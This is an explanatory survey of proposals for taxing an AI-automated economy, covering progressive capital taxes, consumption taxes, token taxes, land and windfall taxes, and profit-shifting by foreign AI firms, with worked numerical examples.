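Trammell and Patel therefore want a tax on capital whose rate rises with wealth. They want it to be global, because owners could otherwise move new investment to countries without it. They concede that it would slow growth more than such a tax would today, for the reason shown in the last table. They would accept slower growth because they see hardly any other way to stop income and wealth from becoming ever more concentrated.

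In January 2026 they added a note on taxing spending instead. A flat tax on consumption, with the revenue paid back in equal amounts, would not discourage saving in an economy without workers. It would equalise what people can buy, but ownership of capital could still become completely concentrated, and the owners might use that power to change the tax. The rich could also delay spending until a friendlier government lowered the rate.

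Trammell and Patel also propose heavier taxes on large inheritances and subsidies for small ones. About half of what people leave to their heirs is money they had meant to spend but died too soon to use, so taxing that half should do little to discourage saving. Another proposal is to make rich people spend a minimum share of their wealth each year, as US foundations must. This would work much like a 100% tax on saving above a certain level.

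A progressive tax on capital is harder to run than a progressive tax on wages. Employers report each worker's pay, but savers can move assets to relatives in lower tax brackets, and Bastani and Waldenström note that tax offices have trouble verifying who the saver is. This is one reason most taxes on capital income are flat.

### Would workers pay for it?

Albrecht replied to Trammell and Patel in January 2026 that the machines they fear will increase inequality also make their tax a bad remedy. Their argument depends on capital growing quickly whenever it earns a good return. But if savers respond so strongly to returns, they will also save less when a tax lowers those returns. Machines then become scarcer until their pre-tax return has risen enough to offset the tax, and wages fall. A global agreement would stop owners from moving capital abroad, but not from spending their money instead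 of investing it.

Albrecht adds that workers lose more when machines can easily replace them. To test this, we repeat the earlier example of a 50% tax with three elasticities of substitution in the next table. In each row the economy starts with capital of 444, output of 100 and wages of 60.

| Elasticity of substitution | Capital | Output | Wages | Tax revenue | Wages plus revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
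| 0.5 | 320 | 87 | 44.9 | 12.8 | 57.7 |
| 1 | 241 | 78 | 47.0 | 9.6 | 56.6 |
| 2 | 147 | 69 | 49.8 | 5.9 | 55.7 |

Albrecht is right that capital and output fall further when substitution is easy. Wages fall by less, because workers who can do without machines lose less when there are fewer machines. But tax revenue shrinks so much that workers end up slightly worse off in total than when substitution is hard, even if they receive all the revenue. The differences between the rows are small compared with the loss in each row.

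The same tax does more damage when capital's share of output is larger. If owners start with 70% of output and the elasticity is one, the tax eventually cuts output and wages by 58%. A high tax on normal returns is therefore a bad idea while wages are shrinking but most people still depend on them.

Once wages are close to zero, the only remaining part of the objection is that capital taxes slow growth, a drawback Trammell and Patel already accept. Albrecht doubts that the economy will reach that point and points out that governments could still tax consumption or land if it did.

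### When a tax on spending is not enough

Korinek and Lockwood agree with Albrecht about the starting point. In their model, a government that taxes the normal return on capital could always make everyone better off by abolishing that tax and raising the consumption tax. This holds with or without workers, but only if the government can raise the consumption tax as far as necessary. In practice, people evade high consumption taxes or make things at home instead of buying them.

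Korinek and Lockwood find that the best tax on capital income in an economy without workers is above zero if the consumption tax is limited and some people own much more than others. The harm from a tax grows roughly with the square of its rate, so a 1% tax does about a hundredth of the harm of a 10% tax while raising about a tenth of the money. The first few percentage points of the tax therefore redistribute income with very little harm. The best rate is higher if the government cannot separate normal returns from rents, since taxing rents does not harm investment.

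A tax on spending also fails if the owners of the machines hardly spend anything. Korinek and Lockwood study an extreme case in which AI systems own all the capital. Each year the AI uses some resources for its own aims, which give people nothing and cannot be taxed. The government takes a share of the rest and gives it to people, and the AI reinvests what is left. They compare this to harvesting a growing tree, where taking more now leaves less to grow.

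With logarithmic utility, the best share to take is 1 − β, where β is the discount factor, regardless of how productive the AI is. When β is 0.96, the share is 4%. It applies to everything the AI holds at the end of the year, including its old machines, so it is much closer to a wealth tax than to a tax on profit. Suppose the AI starts the year with 100 and has 120 after its own spending. People get 4.8, which is 24% of the gain, and the remaining 115.2 goes into next year's production.

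The best rate is higher if people care more about evening out consumption over time. With an elasticity of intertemporal substitution of 0.5 and the same 20% gain, it is 11%. People then receive about 12.7 in the first year, compared with 4.8 under the 4% rate, and capital grows by 7% a year instead of 15%. They prefer this because they expect to be much richer later and want some of that wealth now. After about 14 years, their payments would be smaller than under the 4% rate.

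The model depends on the assumption that the AI spends the same fraction of its resources on its own aims whatever the tax rate. A human owner might respond to a tax on returns by consuming more and investing less, which is why a 50% tax nearly stopped growth in the earlier example. The model also gives no weight to the AI's own welfare.

No AI owns capital on this scale, but Korinek and Lockwood suggest that the same reasoning applies if a few people own the AI industry and are already so rich that they gain little from consuming more. They would reinvest nearly everything, and a tax on spending would never reach the money they reinvest. Corporate income tax could be the starting point for a harvesting tax, but it would need substantial changes. Companies can now deduct depreciation and interest, which roughly exempts the normal return that a harvesting tax is meant to tax in part.

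### What American owners pay now

US taxes on the normal return are low, as the 10% average rate that Dynan and colleagues use for new investment suggests. That average combines Congressional Budget Office rates of 6% on equipment and around 21% on commercial buildings, so a company faces a higher tax rate on an office building than on the servers in it.

Raising the rate on the normal return from 10% to 30% would be much less drastic than the 50% tax. In the formula, with the same capital share, depreciation and required return, it would increase revenue from this source from 1.9% to 6.4% of output. Output and wages would eventually be about 8% lower. The extra revenue would be about three times the 75-year gap in Social Security, but the smaller wage base would widen that gap.

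Billionaires pay little income tax relative to their wealth. Dynan and colleagues cite an estimate by Boll, Saez and Zucman that California's billionaires paid 0.2% of their wealth a year in individual income tax from 2023 to 2025. If their wealth earned 5% a year, the tax would be 4% of their income. The estimate leaves out the corporate tax their companies paid, which lowers the value of their shares. Even so, people can pay little income tax while their wealth is in shares they do not sell.

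The legal scholar Zachary Liscow thinks the existing tax system can reach most of this money. He estimates that it already taxes about 60% of the economic income of the top 0.1%, a measure that includes gains on assets they have not sold. He would raise the top rate of income tax and the corporate rate and end the rule that wipes out tax on gains when the owner dies. If a founder's shares rise from almost nothing to $10 billion before the founder's children inherit and sell them, nobody currently pays income tax on that gain. Ending the rule would bring in $2 billion at a 20% rate.

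### Wealth taxes in California and France

A wealth tax applies to what people own, whether or not it produced any income that year. In the first section, an ordinary bakery earned a normal return of 6%, or $30,000, on equipment worth $500,000. A 2% wealth tax would cost the owner $10,000, a third of the return. The station bakery earned $30,000 in rent on top of the same normal return, so a buyer seeking 6% might pay $1 million for it. The tax would then be $20,000, also a third of the owner's income. A wealth tax therefore falls on rents, but it takes just as large a share of the normal return.

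A wealth tax requires the government to value what people own. That is easy for listed shares but hard for a private AI company that has never made a profit. Its founder might owe tax on a stake worth billions and be unable to pay without selling part of it. It is unclear whether the US Constitution allows a federal wealth tax.

California voted on a state wealth tax in November 2026. Proposition 40 would have imposed a one-time 5% tax on the wealth of residents with more than $1 billion. The healthcare union that sponsored it expected it to raise $100 billion, according to Hwang (2026), in *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California’s wealth tax. It worked*. That implies about $2 trillion of taxable wealth. Voters rejected the measure by 52.8% to 47.2% in the count on 9 November. Opponents had spent more than ten times as much as supporters, and Governor Gavin Newsom and other leading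 Democrats also opposed it.

Opponents warned that billionaires would leave and take their income tax with them. With those income tax payments at 0.2% of wealth a year, a one-time 5% tax equals 25 years of them. Even if every billionaire left after paying the one-time tax, the state would take about 25 years to lose what it had gained. This estimate leaves out interest and any businesses and jobs that followed them.

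In theory, a one-time tax on existing wealth does little harm, as in the opening years of Chamley's model. This holds only if people believe that the government will not repeat the tax. The union plans to return with another proposal in 2028, which would give anyone building a fortune in California a reason to doubt that the tax will be the last.

California voters narrowly approved Proposition 42, which bans the state from taxing people's financial assets, and only another popular vote can undo it, according to ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026). Voters were more willing to tax high incomes. Washington upheld a 9.9% tax on household income over $1 million, Colorado adopted an 8.4% rate above the same threshold, and Californians extended an existing surcharge on incomes above $371,000.

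In France the economist Gabriel Zucman has proposed a minimum tax of 2% a year on fortunes of €100 million or more. Someone with €1 billion who already paid €3 million in income tax would owe another €17 million. An annual tax would raise more over time than a single levy but would also discourage saving more. According to Prospect's *Gabriel Zucman* (2026), he argues that taxing people after they move abroad, as the United States does with its citizens, would keep the rich from escaping the tax.

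The French parliament has repeatedly rejected the Zucman tax. The National Assembly voted it down in October 2025 and again on 16 October 2026. *Budget : la taxe Zucman enflamme les débats à l'Assemblée* (Boursorama, 2026) describes the second debate as already turned towards the 2027 presidential election. In November 2026 the Senate's right-wing and centrist majority also rejected the tax and refused to bring back the country's old wealth tax, according to *Budget 2027 : le Sénat écarte à nouveau la taxe Zucman* (Jacquot, 2026). The French left is still campaigning for higher taxes on the rich.

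## Taxes on spending, AI use, land and monopoly profit

A tax on spending raises money without reducing the reward for saving. Suppose the nurse who saved $1,000 at 4% pays no tax on the return but 37.5% on all purchases. The money buys goods priced at $727 before tax if spent at once, or $3,492 if left to grow to $4,801 over 40 years. The tax takes 27% in both cases, whereas the 50% tax on the return took nothing from a nurse who spent at once and 54% from one who waited 40 years.

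### A wage tax plus a one-off tax on wealth

Shops add a spending tax to the price, while governments quote income tax as a share of pay before tax, so the two rates are not directly comparable. With a 37.5% spending tax, a $100 coat costs $137.50, and the $37.50 tax is 27.3% of what the customer pays. A spending tax at rate τ takes τ/(1 + τ) of the money people spend.

Korinek and Lockwood prove that a constant spending tax at rate τ has the same effect as a wage tax combined with a one-off tax on all the wealth people own when the spending tax begins, both at the rate τ/(1 + τ). A worker who earns $1,000 can buy the same goods whether the government takes $273 from their wages or when they spend the money. Someone who already has $1,000 in the bank can buy only $727 of goods, as if the government had taken $273 from the account. The return on new savings is untaxed.

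A one-off tax on wealth would raise a huge sum on the first day, and the government would have to invest it to pay for later years. A spending tax would raise the same value gradually, as owners spend. The equivalence also depends on the spending tax rate staying constant. If shoppers expected the rate to fall from 37.5% to 20% next year, many would put off buying a car.

Economists rarely recommend an explicit one-off tax on wealth, because owners would see it as expropriation and would not believe a promise never to repeat it. A surprise rise in a spending tax also takes part of existing wealth, but through a tax that most countries already have.

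Korinek and Lockwood estimate the rate at which a single tax would raise all current US tax revenue, about a quarter of GDP. Personal income is about 80% of GDP, so a flat income tax would have to be 31%. Consumption is about two thirds of GDP, so a spending tax would have to be 37.5% if people paid it on every purchase, or almost 42% if a tenth of spending escaped it. For comparison, the highest standard rate of VAT in the European Union is Hungary's 27%, and European countries levy VAT on top of heavy taxes on wages.

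### Why the spending tax matters more when few people work

A spending tax currently discourages work as much as the equivalent wage tax does. Someone who works an extra hour for $100 can buy $73 of goods under either tax. Replacing wage taxes with a spending tax therefore gains little as long as wages are most of people's income.

A spending tax has an advantage when wages shrink, because it applies to whatever people spend, wherever they got the money. If people in the example economy consume two thirds of output, a 36% spending tax raises the 24 that the government needs before automation. After automation, the same rate raises 48, enough for pensions and public services to keep pace with output. The fall in wages from 60 to 20 doesn't change the revenue as long as people still consume two thirds of output.

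When nobody works, a spending tax cannot discourage work. Korinek and Lockwood show that in such an economy, the government could bring people's consumption as close together as it liked by taxing spending and paying the revenue back to everyone in equal amounts. Suppose two people consume 200 between them. Without the tax, one owns almost all the capital and could afford 190, while the other could afford 10. The tax and equal payments could bring each person's consumption as close to 100 as the government liked.

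| Spending tax | Equivalent one-off tax on wealth | Owner consumes | Other person consumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 190 | 10 |
| 37.5% | 27% | 165 | 35 |
| 100% | 50% | 145 | 55 |
| 900% | 90% | 109 | 91 |

Even in the last row, the owner has no reason to invest less, because money saved for later still earns its full return. Korinek and Lockwood use this result to argue that the spending tax should be the main tax once labour matters little, not to suggest a 900% rate. They argue that the rate should then depend on how much people evade or avoid the tax.

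### Who would pay, and what limits the rate

Pensioners who live on savings would pay a tax on spending in full. A retired couple with $400,000 in the bank, saved from wages on which they had already paid income tax, could buy only what $291,000 bought before. Cutting income tax at the same time would help workers but not the couple. Pensioners with money in a tax-deductible retirement account would lose less if income tax fell, because they still owe it on what they withdraw. Pensioners on US Social Security would be mostly protected if the tax raised shop prices, because their benefits rise with consumer prices, but the government would have to spend part of the revenue on those higher benefits.

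Growiec and colleagues point out that consumption taxes generally take a larger share of income from poor people than from rich ones. If a 37.5% tax is added to prices, a household that earns $30,000 and spends it all pays $8,200 in tax, or 27% of its income. An owner who earns $1 million and spends $250,000 pays $68,000, or 7%. The owner's other $750,000 would be taxed only when someone spends it. Returning some of the revenue in equal payments would offset much of the burden on poorer households. With a payment of $15,000 a year, the poorer household would pay $12,300 in tax and end up $2,700 better off than with neither the tax nor the payment. A government could also tax each household on its income minus its savings, at rates that rise with spending.

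High rates also make evasion more profitable. A customer who pays a plumber $1,000 in cash saves $375 in tax, and tax offices can't inspect every job. The government could recover some of the lost revenue by taxing pipes and taps more heavily, since the plumber has to buy them in a shop. Economists call this kind of adjustment Ramsey taxation.

People pay no spending tax on work they do for themselves. Suppose it costs $1 to run a dishwasher once, counting the machine, power and detergent. Washing up by hand uses 10 cents of soap and time that the household values at $1.20, so the dishwasher is the better choice. A 37.5% tax raises the cost of the dishwasher to $1.38 but the cost of washing by hand to only $1.34, so the household washes by hand. Taxing the soap at 100% would raise the cost of hand washing to $1.40 and make the dishwasher the better choice again. Korinek and Lockwood expect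 such distortions to matter more after automation, when the spending tax is higher, so they see a stronger case than today for taxing goods at different rates.

Matthew Weinzierl, an economist at Harvard Business School who commented on an earlier draft, is less worried about the design of the tax. In *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, Weinzierl (2025) points out that most rich countries already have VAT, and that the US income tax already resembles a spending tax for most households because many kinds of saving are deductible. If AI makes the economy much richer, the rates could be fairly low. In the example economy, an 18% spending tax after automation would raise the original revenue of 24. Weinzierl accepts that governments will probably rely more on spending taxes, but he is more concerned about what displaced workers will do and whether people will still regard the economic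 system as legitimate. Taxes on capital may be worth the slower growth if they make the system acceptable to people who own little. He also doubts that a basic income alone will be enough, and would use some of the revenue to subsidise work.

Low rates are possible only if people spend most of the new income. Suppose workers in the example economy spend all of their 20 after automation, while owners spend a quarter of their 180 and reinvest the rest. Consumption is then 65, slightly less than before automation, although output has doubled. A 36% spending tax raises 23, and raising 48 would require a 74% rate. The government could borrow against what the owners will spend later, but some owners may never spend the money. In that case, Korinek and Lockwood would tax the capital itself.

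### Taxes on the use of AI

Many politicians would rather tax AI than consumer spending. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists taxes on data centres, chips, data, AI companies' products and employers who automate. Gordon and Patel observe in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* that lawmakers have started to choose between such taxes before deciding what they want a tax to achieve. A tax meant to replace lost wage taxes needs a large base that grows with the economy, whereas a tax meant to slow layoffs succeeds when its base shrinks.

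A token tax applies to the use of AI models, which AI companies measure in tokens, the small pieces of text or other data that a model reads and produces. Its effect depends on who the customer is. If a family pays $20 a month for an AI assistant, a 10% token tax costs it $2 and works like any other tax on spending. If a furniture maker spends $1 million on AI to design chairs and answer customers, the same tax costs it $100,000. It may go back to a more expensive way of doing the work, like the laundry that returned to ironing by hand. VAT avoids this problem because businesses reclaim the VAT on what they buy. Korinek and Lockwood therefore recommend collecting token taxes through VAT or sales taxes and exempting business use. A compute tax instead falls on the equipment itself.

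They treat digital services taxes, which are usually a percentage of online companies' subscription fees or transactions, the same way. Their plain-language article for Brookings includes streaming, cloud storage and AI assistants, taxed when a consumer buys them. A tax on a driverless taxi ride or a cleaning robot's visit would also be a tax on spending, while a tax on the taxi or the robot would be a tax on capital.

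If only final users pay, however, it is not obvious why AI needs its own tax. VAT already taxes a family's AI subscription and, through the price of a chair, the AI used to make it. Muresianu's *When Taxing AI, Don't Reinvent the Wheel*, written for the US think tank Tax Foundation, argues that governments should shift towards general consumption taxes whatever happens with AI, and should not introduce special taxes for extreme scenarios. The economist Douglas Holtz-Eakin, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive*, also thinks existing income and consumption taxes can handle AI.

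A separate tax on AI use is most useful where general consumption taxes have gaps. The United States, for example, has no VAT, and many states' sales taxes exclude digital services.

Governments can also tax businesses' use of AI deliberately. Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz argue that when redistribution is costly, a government should accept some inefficiency in production and tax technology that replaces workers, so that companies develop tools that help workers instead. Korinek and Lockwood say the same logic applies to token taxes. But it no longer holds once AI has made most labour nearly worthless, because better tools would no longer raise pay by much. A token tax on businesses therefore makes sense at most in the early part of the transition.

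### Counting tokens

In *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) make the fullest case for a tax on AI use. They would charge a percentage of the bill and exempt business use and AI companies whose revenue is below a threshold. The customer's country would collect the money wherever the computers were, so it could also tax foreign sellers. They think the tax would be easier to enforce than other taxes on automation because most AI runs in the data centres of cloud companies, which already record what their customers run.

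An AI company could still cheat. The same sentence can be split into more or fewer tokens, so a company could report a low count. It could claim that a customer had used a cheaper model, or leave out the reasoning that a model produces before its answer and that customers often do not see. Irwin and colleagues propose three successive checks:

- The cloud company estimates the number of tokens from its own records, without access to the inside of the model.
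- If that fails, the tax office charges a standard amount based on average use of that type of model. Norway taxes oil companies in a similar way, using standard prices instead of the ones companies report.
- As a last resort, auditors inspect how the model generates its output.

Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that the first two checks still have unsolved technical problems, so for now a tax office would need the third, which companies will resist because it exposes trade secrets. None of the checks covers a business that runs a freely available model on its own machines, so Irwin and colleagues suggest a register of advanced chips for those cases.

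Much of this is unnecessary if the tax is on the price. A 10% tax on a $20 bill is $2 however many tokens the family used. Counting tokens matters when AI has no separate price, for example because an office program includes it at no extra charge, or when the government sets a fixed fee per token. A critic in the Bloomberg Government article warns that a tax is in trouble if nobody can define its base, but this applies mainly to a fee per token.

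A token tax can be a percentage of the price or a fixed fee per token, and each has a drawback. Irwin and colleagues prefer a token tax to a compute tax partly because halving the computing a model needs for the same work would halve the compute tax but leave the token tax unchanged. That is true of a fixed fee, but they propose a 10% charge, which falls whenever the price does. A fixed fee stays the same per token but becomes a larger share of the price as AI gets cheaper. A fee of 10 cents per million tokens is 10% of a $1 price and 200% of a 5-cent price.

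The most developed US proposal is H.R. 10044, a House bill from August 2026 sponsored by Greg Casar, Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that AI companies would pay 2% of the value of their tokens or 3% of their AI revenue, whichever is more. The rates would rise as unemployment rose above 5%. The money would create jobs in areas such as housing construction and care for children and older people. The bill text published by the U.S. Congress would set up a Work Protection Administration in the Department of Labor.

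The 2% charge on tokens would exceed the 3% charge on AI revenue only if a company's tokens were worth more than one and a half times that revenue. That might happen if the company gave away a lot of AI use or consumed its own tokens. Most companies would pay the tax on revenue, which takes a larger share of profit from those with low profit margins. A 3% tax takes 30% of the profit of a company that earns 10 cents per dollar of sales, but 7.5% if it earns 40 cents. Companies that make a loss would also have to pay.

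Tying the rate to unemployment would bring in more money when more people need help, but it would also raise the tax in a recession that had nothing to do with AI. At the starting rates, the tax would do little for pensions. Even if the entire $1.4 trillion forecast for AI spending next year counted as revenue, a 3% tax would raise $42 billion, a fortieth of what Social Security pays out.

Osmonbekov reports that Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, said the company was willing to pay a higher rate, a token tax of 10%.

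### Will there be enough tokens to tax?

Growiec and colleagues rank the token tax last among the policies they compare. At first it could reduce inequality more than a tax on capital, because fewer people own AI companies than own shares and buildings. But they expect it to raise very little in the long run, as AI software's share of income falls towards zero.

Suppose AI software earns 20 out of an output of 200, and a 10% tax on those earnings raises 2. If output later reaches 800 but the software's share falls to 1%, the same tax raises 0.8. Pensions that kept pace with output would have quadrupled.

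This objection is weaker against the tax Irwin and colleagues have in mind. Growiec and colleagues tax what software owners earn, while Irwin and colleagues tax the customer's bill, which also covers the chips and electricity behind each token. If an AI company charges $100 and spends $70 on hardware and power, competition could wipe out the other $30 and still leave $70 to tax. In a fully automated economy, where nearly all income goes to hardware owners, the part of the bill that covers hardware and power could become very large.

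Exempting business use limits the tax base more. Households would receive most of what AI makes as medicines, meals, journeys and houses, but a token tax on final users would apply only to the AI they buy directly. To tax the rest, the government would have to tax either businesses' use of AI, which damages production, or spending in general.

### Land

A tax on land does not reduce the amount of land. Suppose the ground under a shop rents for $10,000 a year, excluding the building, and investors want a 5% return, so the plot sells for $200,000. The government then takes half of the ground rent. The landlord cannot pass the tax on, because the tenant was already paying as much as the site was worth to any shop. The rent stays at $10,000, the owner keeps $5,000, and the price of the plot falls to $100,000. A new buyer still earns 5%, so whoever owned the plot when the government announced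 the tax bears all of it. The economy produces as much as before.

A new land tax can be hard on individuals. It lowers land prices, so someone who bought a plot last year with a $150,000 mortgage may owe more than the plot is worth. A pensioner who owns a house in an expensive city may lack the income to pay the tax. Governments can phase in the tax, or let pensioners put off paying until the house is sold or inherited.

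Land has further advantages as a tax base in an automated economy. Growiec and colleagues note that data centres and factories need it, that nobody can move it abroad, and that its returns have grown greatly in recent decades. If an AI company offered $50,000 a year for the shop's site because it was next to a power line, the tax would rise from $5,000 to $25,000 at the same rate.

The main practical difficulty with a land tax is separating the value of the land from the value of what people have done to it. A field may be valuable because its owner drained it, and a tax on its full value would discourage other owners from draining theirs. Most existing property taxes include the building, so they also reduce construction. Trammell and Patel estimate that all natural resources provide less than 5% of total income, so even a tax that took all of it could not replace the 14% of GDP that rich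 countries now raise directly from wages.

Korinek and Lockwood extend their equivalence to land and other things that nobody can produce more of. A spending tax works like a permanent tax on the income from them, again at the rate τ/(1 + τ). A 37.5% spending tax therefore already reduces what landowners can buy with their rents by 27%. A separate land tax matters most if evasion or politics keeps the spending tax low.

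Besides land, they list radio spectrum, orbital slots for satellites, rare earth deposits and unique datasets. The supply of some of these is less fixed than it looks. Known deposits of rare earths are limited, but mining companies look for new ones only if they expect to keep enough of the profit. Companies likewise spend years collecting a dataset only if they expect to keep enough of the profit from it.

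### Monopoly profit and windfalls

AI could also produce large monopoly profits if a few companies dominate the market. Suppose a company spends $10 a month to serve each customer and earns the most by charging $30. If the government takes half of the $20 profit, $30 is still the most profitable price, so the company charges and produces the same as before. If competition or antitrust action brought the price down to $10 instead, customers would keep the $20 and the government would have no monopoly profit to tax. People would be better off overall, but pensions would need another source of revenue.

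In theory, a cash-flow tax collects only rents. Companies deduct everything they invest in the year they spend it, as they already can with equipment in the United States, but cannot deduct interest. The $100,000 machine that earned a normal 6% return was in effect untaxed under such a deduction. If the machine brought in $130,000 instead, the government would collect $27,300 at a 21% rate, which is more than the $21,000 it gave up through the deduction a year earlier, plus interest.

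The ban on deducting interest is essential because without it the tax would subsidise investment that was not worth its cost. If the company borrowed the other $79,000 of the machine's price at 6% and could deduct the interest, it would profit from buying a machine that returned only 4.7%.

Windfall taxes are a less precise way to tax the same income. Faivre and Cen define them as taxes on returns above a threshold of ordinary profit, which may come from market power, scarcity or a crisis. Applying the threshold requires measuring how much a company has invested, which is hard for AI companies. Suppose a company spends $10 billion a year for five years on researchers and on training models, buys $5 billion of servers, and then earns $8 billion a year. Its return is 160% if only the servers count as investment, but about 15% if everything it spent does. A 50% tax on profit above a 10% return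 would cost it $3.75 billion a year on the first measure and $1.25 billion on the second.

An unexpected windfall tax cannot discourage investment that companies have already made, but investors who expect a tax will put less into risky projects if, as with the ten medicines, it takes from the success without compensating for the failures. Korinek and Lockwood suggest combining a moderate tax on AI capital with a heavier tax on returns above a set level.

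Under some proposals, AI companies would voluntarily promise to share exceptionally large profits before those profits exist. Such a promise, called a windfall clause, might cover half of any profit above $1 trillion a year. No company has ever earned that much, so the promise costs almost nothing today, and shareholders who buy later know about it. If AI turns out to be less important than expected, the company owes nothing. If it did earn $3 trillion in a year, it would owe $1 trillion, about 60% of what Social Security now pays out annually.

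Korinek and Lockwood value windfall clauses as insurance of this kind, and would adopt them before wages shrink. But a clause would raise nothing if ten companies earned $900 billion each, or if competition passed most of the gains on to customers. It binds only the companies that sign, and a signatory might later move its profits to a subsidiary that had not signed. A court would have to enforce the promise against a company that had by then become richer than most governments.

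## When the machines are owned abroad

A tax on monopoly profit helps a country only if it can collect the tax. The leading AI companies are American or Chinese, so most other governments would have to collect from foreign owners whose income leaves the country.

If foreigners own half of the capital in the example economy after automation, 90 of the 180 in capital income goes abroad. Residents keep 20 in wages and 90 in capital income, or 110 of the 200 in output.

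| | Residents own everything | Foreigners own half and pay 15% | Foreigners own half and pay nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents' income before tax | 200 | 110 | 110 |
| Tax on wages at 30% | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Tax on residents' capital income at 15% | 27 | 13.5 | 13.5 |
| Tax on foreign owners | 0 | 13.5 | 0 |
| Total revenue | 33 | 33 | 19.5 |

If the foreign owners' income escapes tax, the government collects 19.5, down from 24 before automation, even though output has doubled. Pensions that doubled along with output would cost 18, almost all of that revenue. Workers' contributions would cover 3, and collecting the other 15 from resident owners would take an extra tax of 16.7% on their income, twice the 8.3% needed when residents owned everything.

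A spending tax also raises less, because foreign owners spend their income in their own countries. If residents spend two thirds of what they earn, the 36% tax that would have raised 48 now raises 26.

Growiec and colleagues point out that it makes no difference to the people of such a country whether the missing income goes to foreigners or to autonomous AI systems. But residents can buy shares in foreign companies, which the example leaves out. A country whose pension funds owned enough of the AI industry would get much of the money back.

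### How profit leaves as royalties

Suppose an AI company sells $100 million of services a year to businesses in a country with a 25% corporate tax. It can move most of the profit elsewhere in five steps:

1. The company transfers the rights to its model to a subsidiary in a tax haven with a 5% rate, ideally before the model has earned much, when the rights look cheap.
2. A local subsidiary sells the service and collects the $100 million.
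3. The local subsidiary spends $10 million on staff and pays the haven subsidiary an $85 million royalty for the model. The royalty is a business expense, so it reduces taxable profit.
4. The local subsidiary has $5 million of profit left and pays $1.25 million in tax.
5. The haven subsidiary spends $25 million on computers and research and pays $3 million in tax on the remaining $60 million.

If the customers' country had taxed the group's whole profit of $65 million at 25%, it would have collected $16.25 million.

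Tax rules generally require the royalty to match what an unrelated company would pay for the same rights. But nobody else sells the same model, so a tax office that thinks $85 million is too much has no market price to compare it with. Some companies need no local subsidiary. British and European customers of a provider such as OpenAI sign contracts with its Irish company or its American parent, according to *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*. Traditional tax systems depend on a company having a factory, an office or staff in the country (Bajpai 2026, *The UN Global Tax Treaty, Explained*).

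Robots are easier to tax than AI models because they have to be physically present where they work, but the difference may shrink as robots come to depend on valuable software. A foreign robot maker could sell a machine close to cost and charge $15,000 a year for the software that controls it. The machine would then earn an ordinary return, and any profit above that would leave the country as a licence fee.

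### A simulated country that imports its AI

*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* compares the taxes such a country could use. It models 2,000 households, a business sector, a government and the rest of the world over 600 periods, with each payment by one counted as income for another. Robots work alongside routine workers and AI alongside office workers, and machines eventually do about 95% of routine tasks and 99% of office tasks. Robots and computers earn only what competition allows, but a foreign company owns the AI model and charges a fee equal to a quarter of the value added in office work, or about 13% of the country's output.

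| Taxes in force | Revenue from capital, % of output | Share of the country's capital that foreigners end up owning |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate tax only | 0.0 | 69% |
| 15% tax on robots' income | 1.5 | 64% |
| 10% levy on AI revenue | 3.7 | 51% |
| 30% withholding tax on the licence fee, paid out to residents | 4.0 | 40% |
| Robot tax and AI levy together | 5.2 | 48% |

The corporate tax collects almost nothing, partly because firms can deduct the licence fee from their local profits. Investors also keep adding machines until the income from another one just covers its wear, which leaves no profit to tax. The robot tax still raises 1.5% of output, presumably because it applies to what robots earn before the cost of replacing them. Together, the robot tax and the AI levy raise well under half of the 14% of GDP that rich countries now collect directly from wages.

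Profit disappears in the model because people save fixed shares of their income whatever the return. If savers stopped adding machines when returns got too low, as Albrecht expects, machines would keep earning a normal return, and a corporate tax without full deductions for investment would raise some revenue.

Foreign ownership rises because the AI company spends its fee income on shares in the country's businesses. The 69% figure is extreme because, in the main version, the company can't spend the money on anything else. If it took all the income home as goods, it would own none of the capital, but the country would invest less and its output would be roughly a quarter lower.

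The AI levy applies to sales to the country's customers, so its revenue doesn't fall if the company moves its computers abroad, but it does fall if the company books the fee in another country. In a version that combines several taxes, revenue falls from about 7.6% to 5.3% of output as the company becomes more willing to book fees abroad. The company may also respond to taxes by offering less AI, which lowers output by about a fifth in one version. Revenue still rises as the levy increases to 40%, the highest rate in the study.

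All of this depends on a large and lasting licence fee, which the study assumes and does not estimate. The ranking of the taxes stays the same when the fee is between 10% and 40% of the value added in office work. But AI developers such as OpenAI still lose money, and competition from models that anyone can download and run, such as DeepSeek's, could eliminate the fee. Foreigners would then own hardly any of the country's capital, and the government would have no fee to tax. A government that cares more about cheap AI and domestic ownership than about revenue could support downloadable models instead of taxing the fee.

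### Collecting where the customers are

The next table applies the main defences to the $100 million of AI sales. It ignores the effect of one tax on another.

| Defence | What the government taxes | Customers' country collects |
|---|---|---|
| None | Local profit of $5 million | $1.25 million |
| 2% digital services tax | Sales of $100 million | $3.25 million |
| 10% withholding tax | Royalty of $85 million | $9.75 million |
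| 15% global minimum tax | Haven profit of $60 million | $1.25 million, while the haven collects another $6 million |
| Sharing out profit by sales, with a 25% tax | Whole profit of $65 million | $16.25 million |

Dividing a company's profit among countries by sales works best because the company can move its patents to a tax haven but not its customers. In 2021 governments agreed to reallocate part of the largest multinationals' profits to the countries where they sell, but they have not done so. In late October 2026 governments asked the OECD for a plan to continue work on taxing the digital economy, according to Law360's *Countries Want OECD Plan To Tax Digital Economy*.

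VAT also applies where the customer lives, but it would raise nothing directly from the sales in the table, because businesses reclaim it. When households buy AI services, the foreign company may bear most of a percentage tax on sales if it has market power. The monopolist from the previous section spends $10 a month to serve a customer and charges $30. If it loses customers at a steady pace as the price rises and has none left at $50, a 10% tax on its sales would lead it to charge $30.56. Each customer would pay 56 cents more, and the company would receive $2.50 less per customer after tax. If competition had already brought the price down to $10, the tax would raise it to $11.11 and customers would bear the whole tax.

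Digital services taxes, such as the 2% tax that Britain introduced in 2020, are hard to avoid because companies can't move sales as easily as profit. The main obstacle to these taxes is the United States, which regards them as discrimination against its companies. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* describes how the US government prepared 25% tariffs in response to such taxes between 2019 and 2021, suspended them, and then renewed the threat in 2025. Canada has since repealed its tax, and India has dropped a similar levy.

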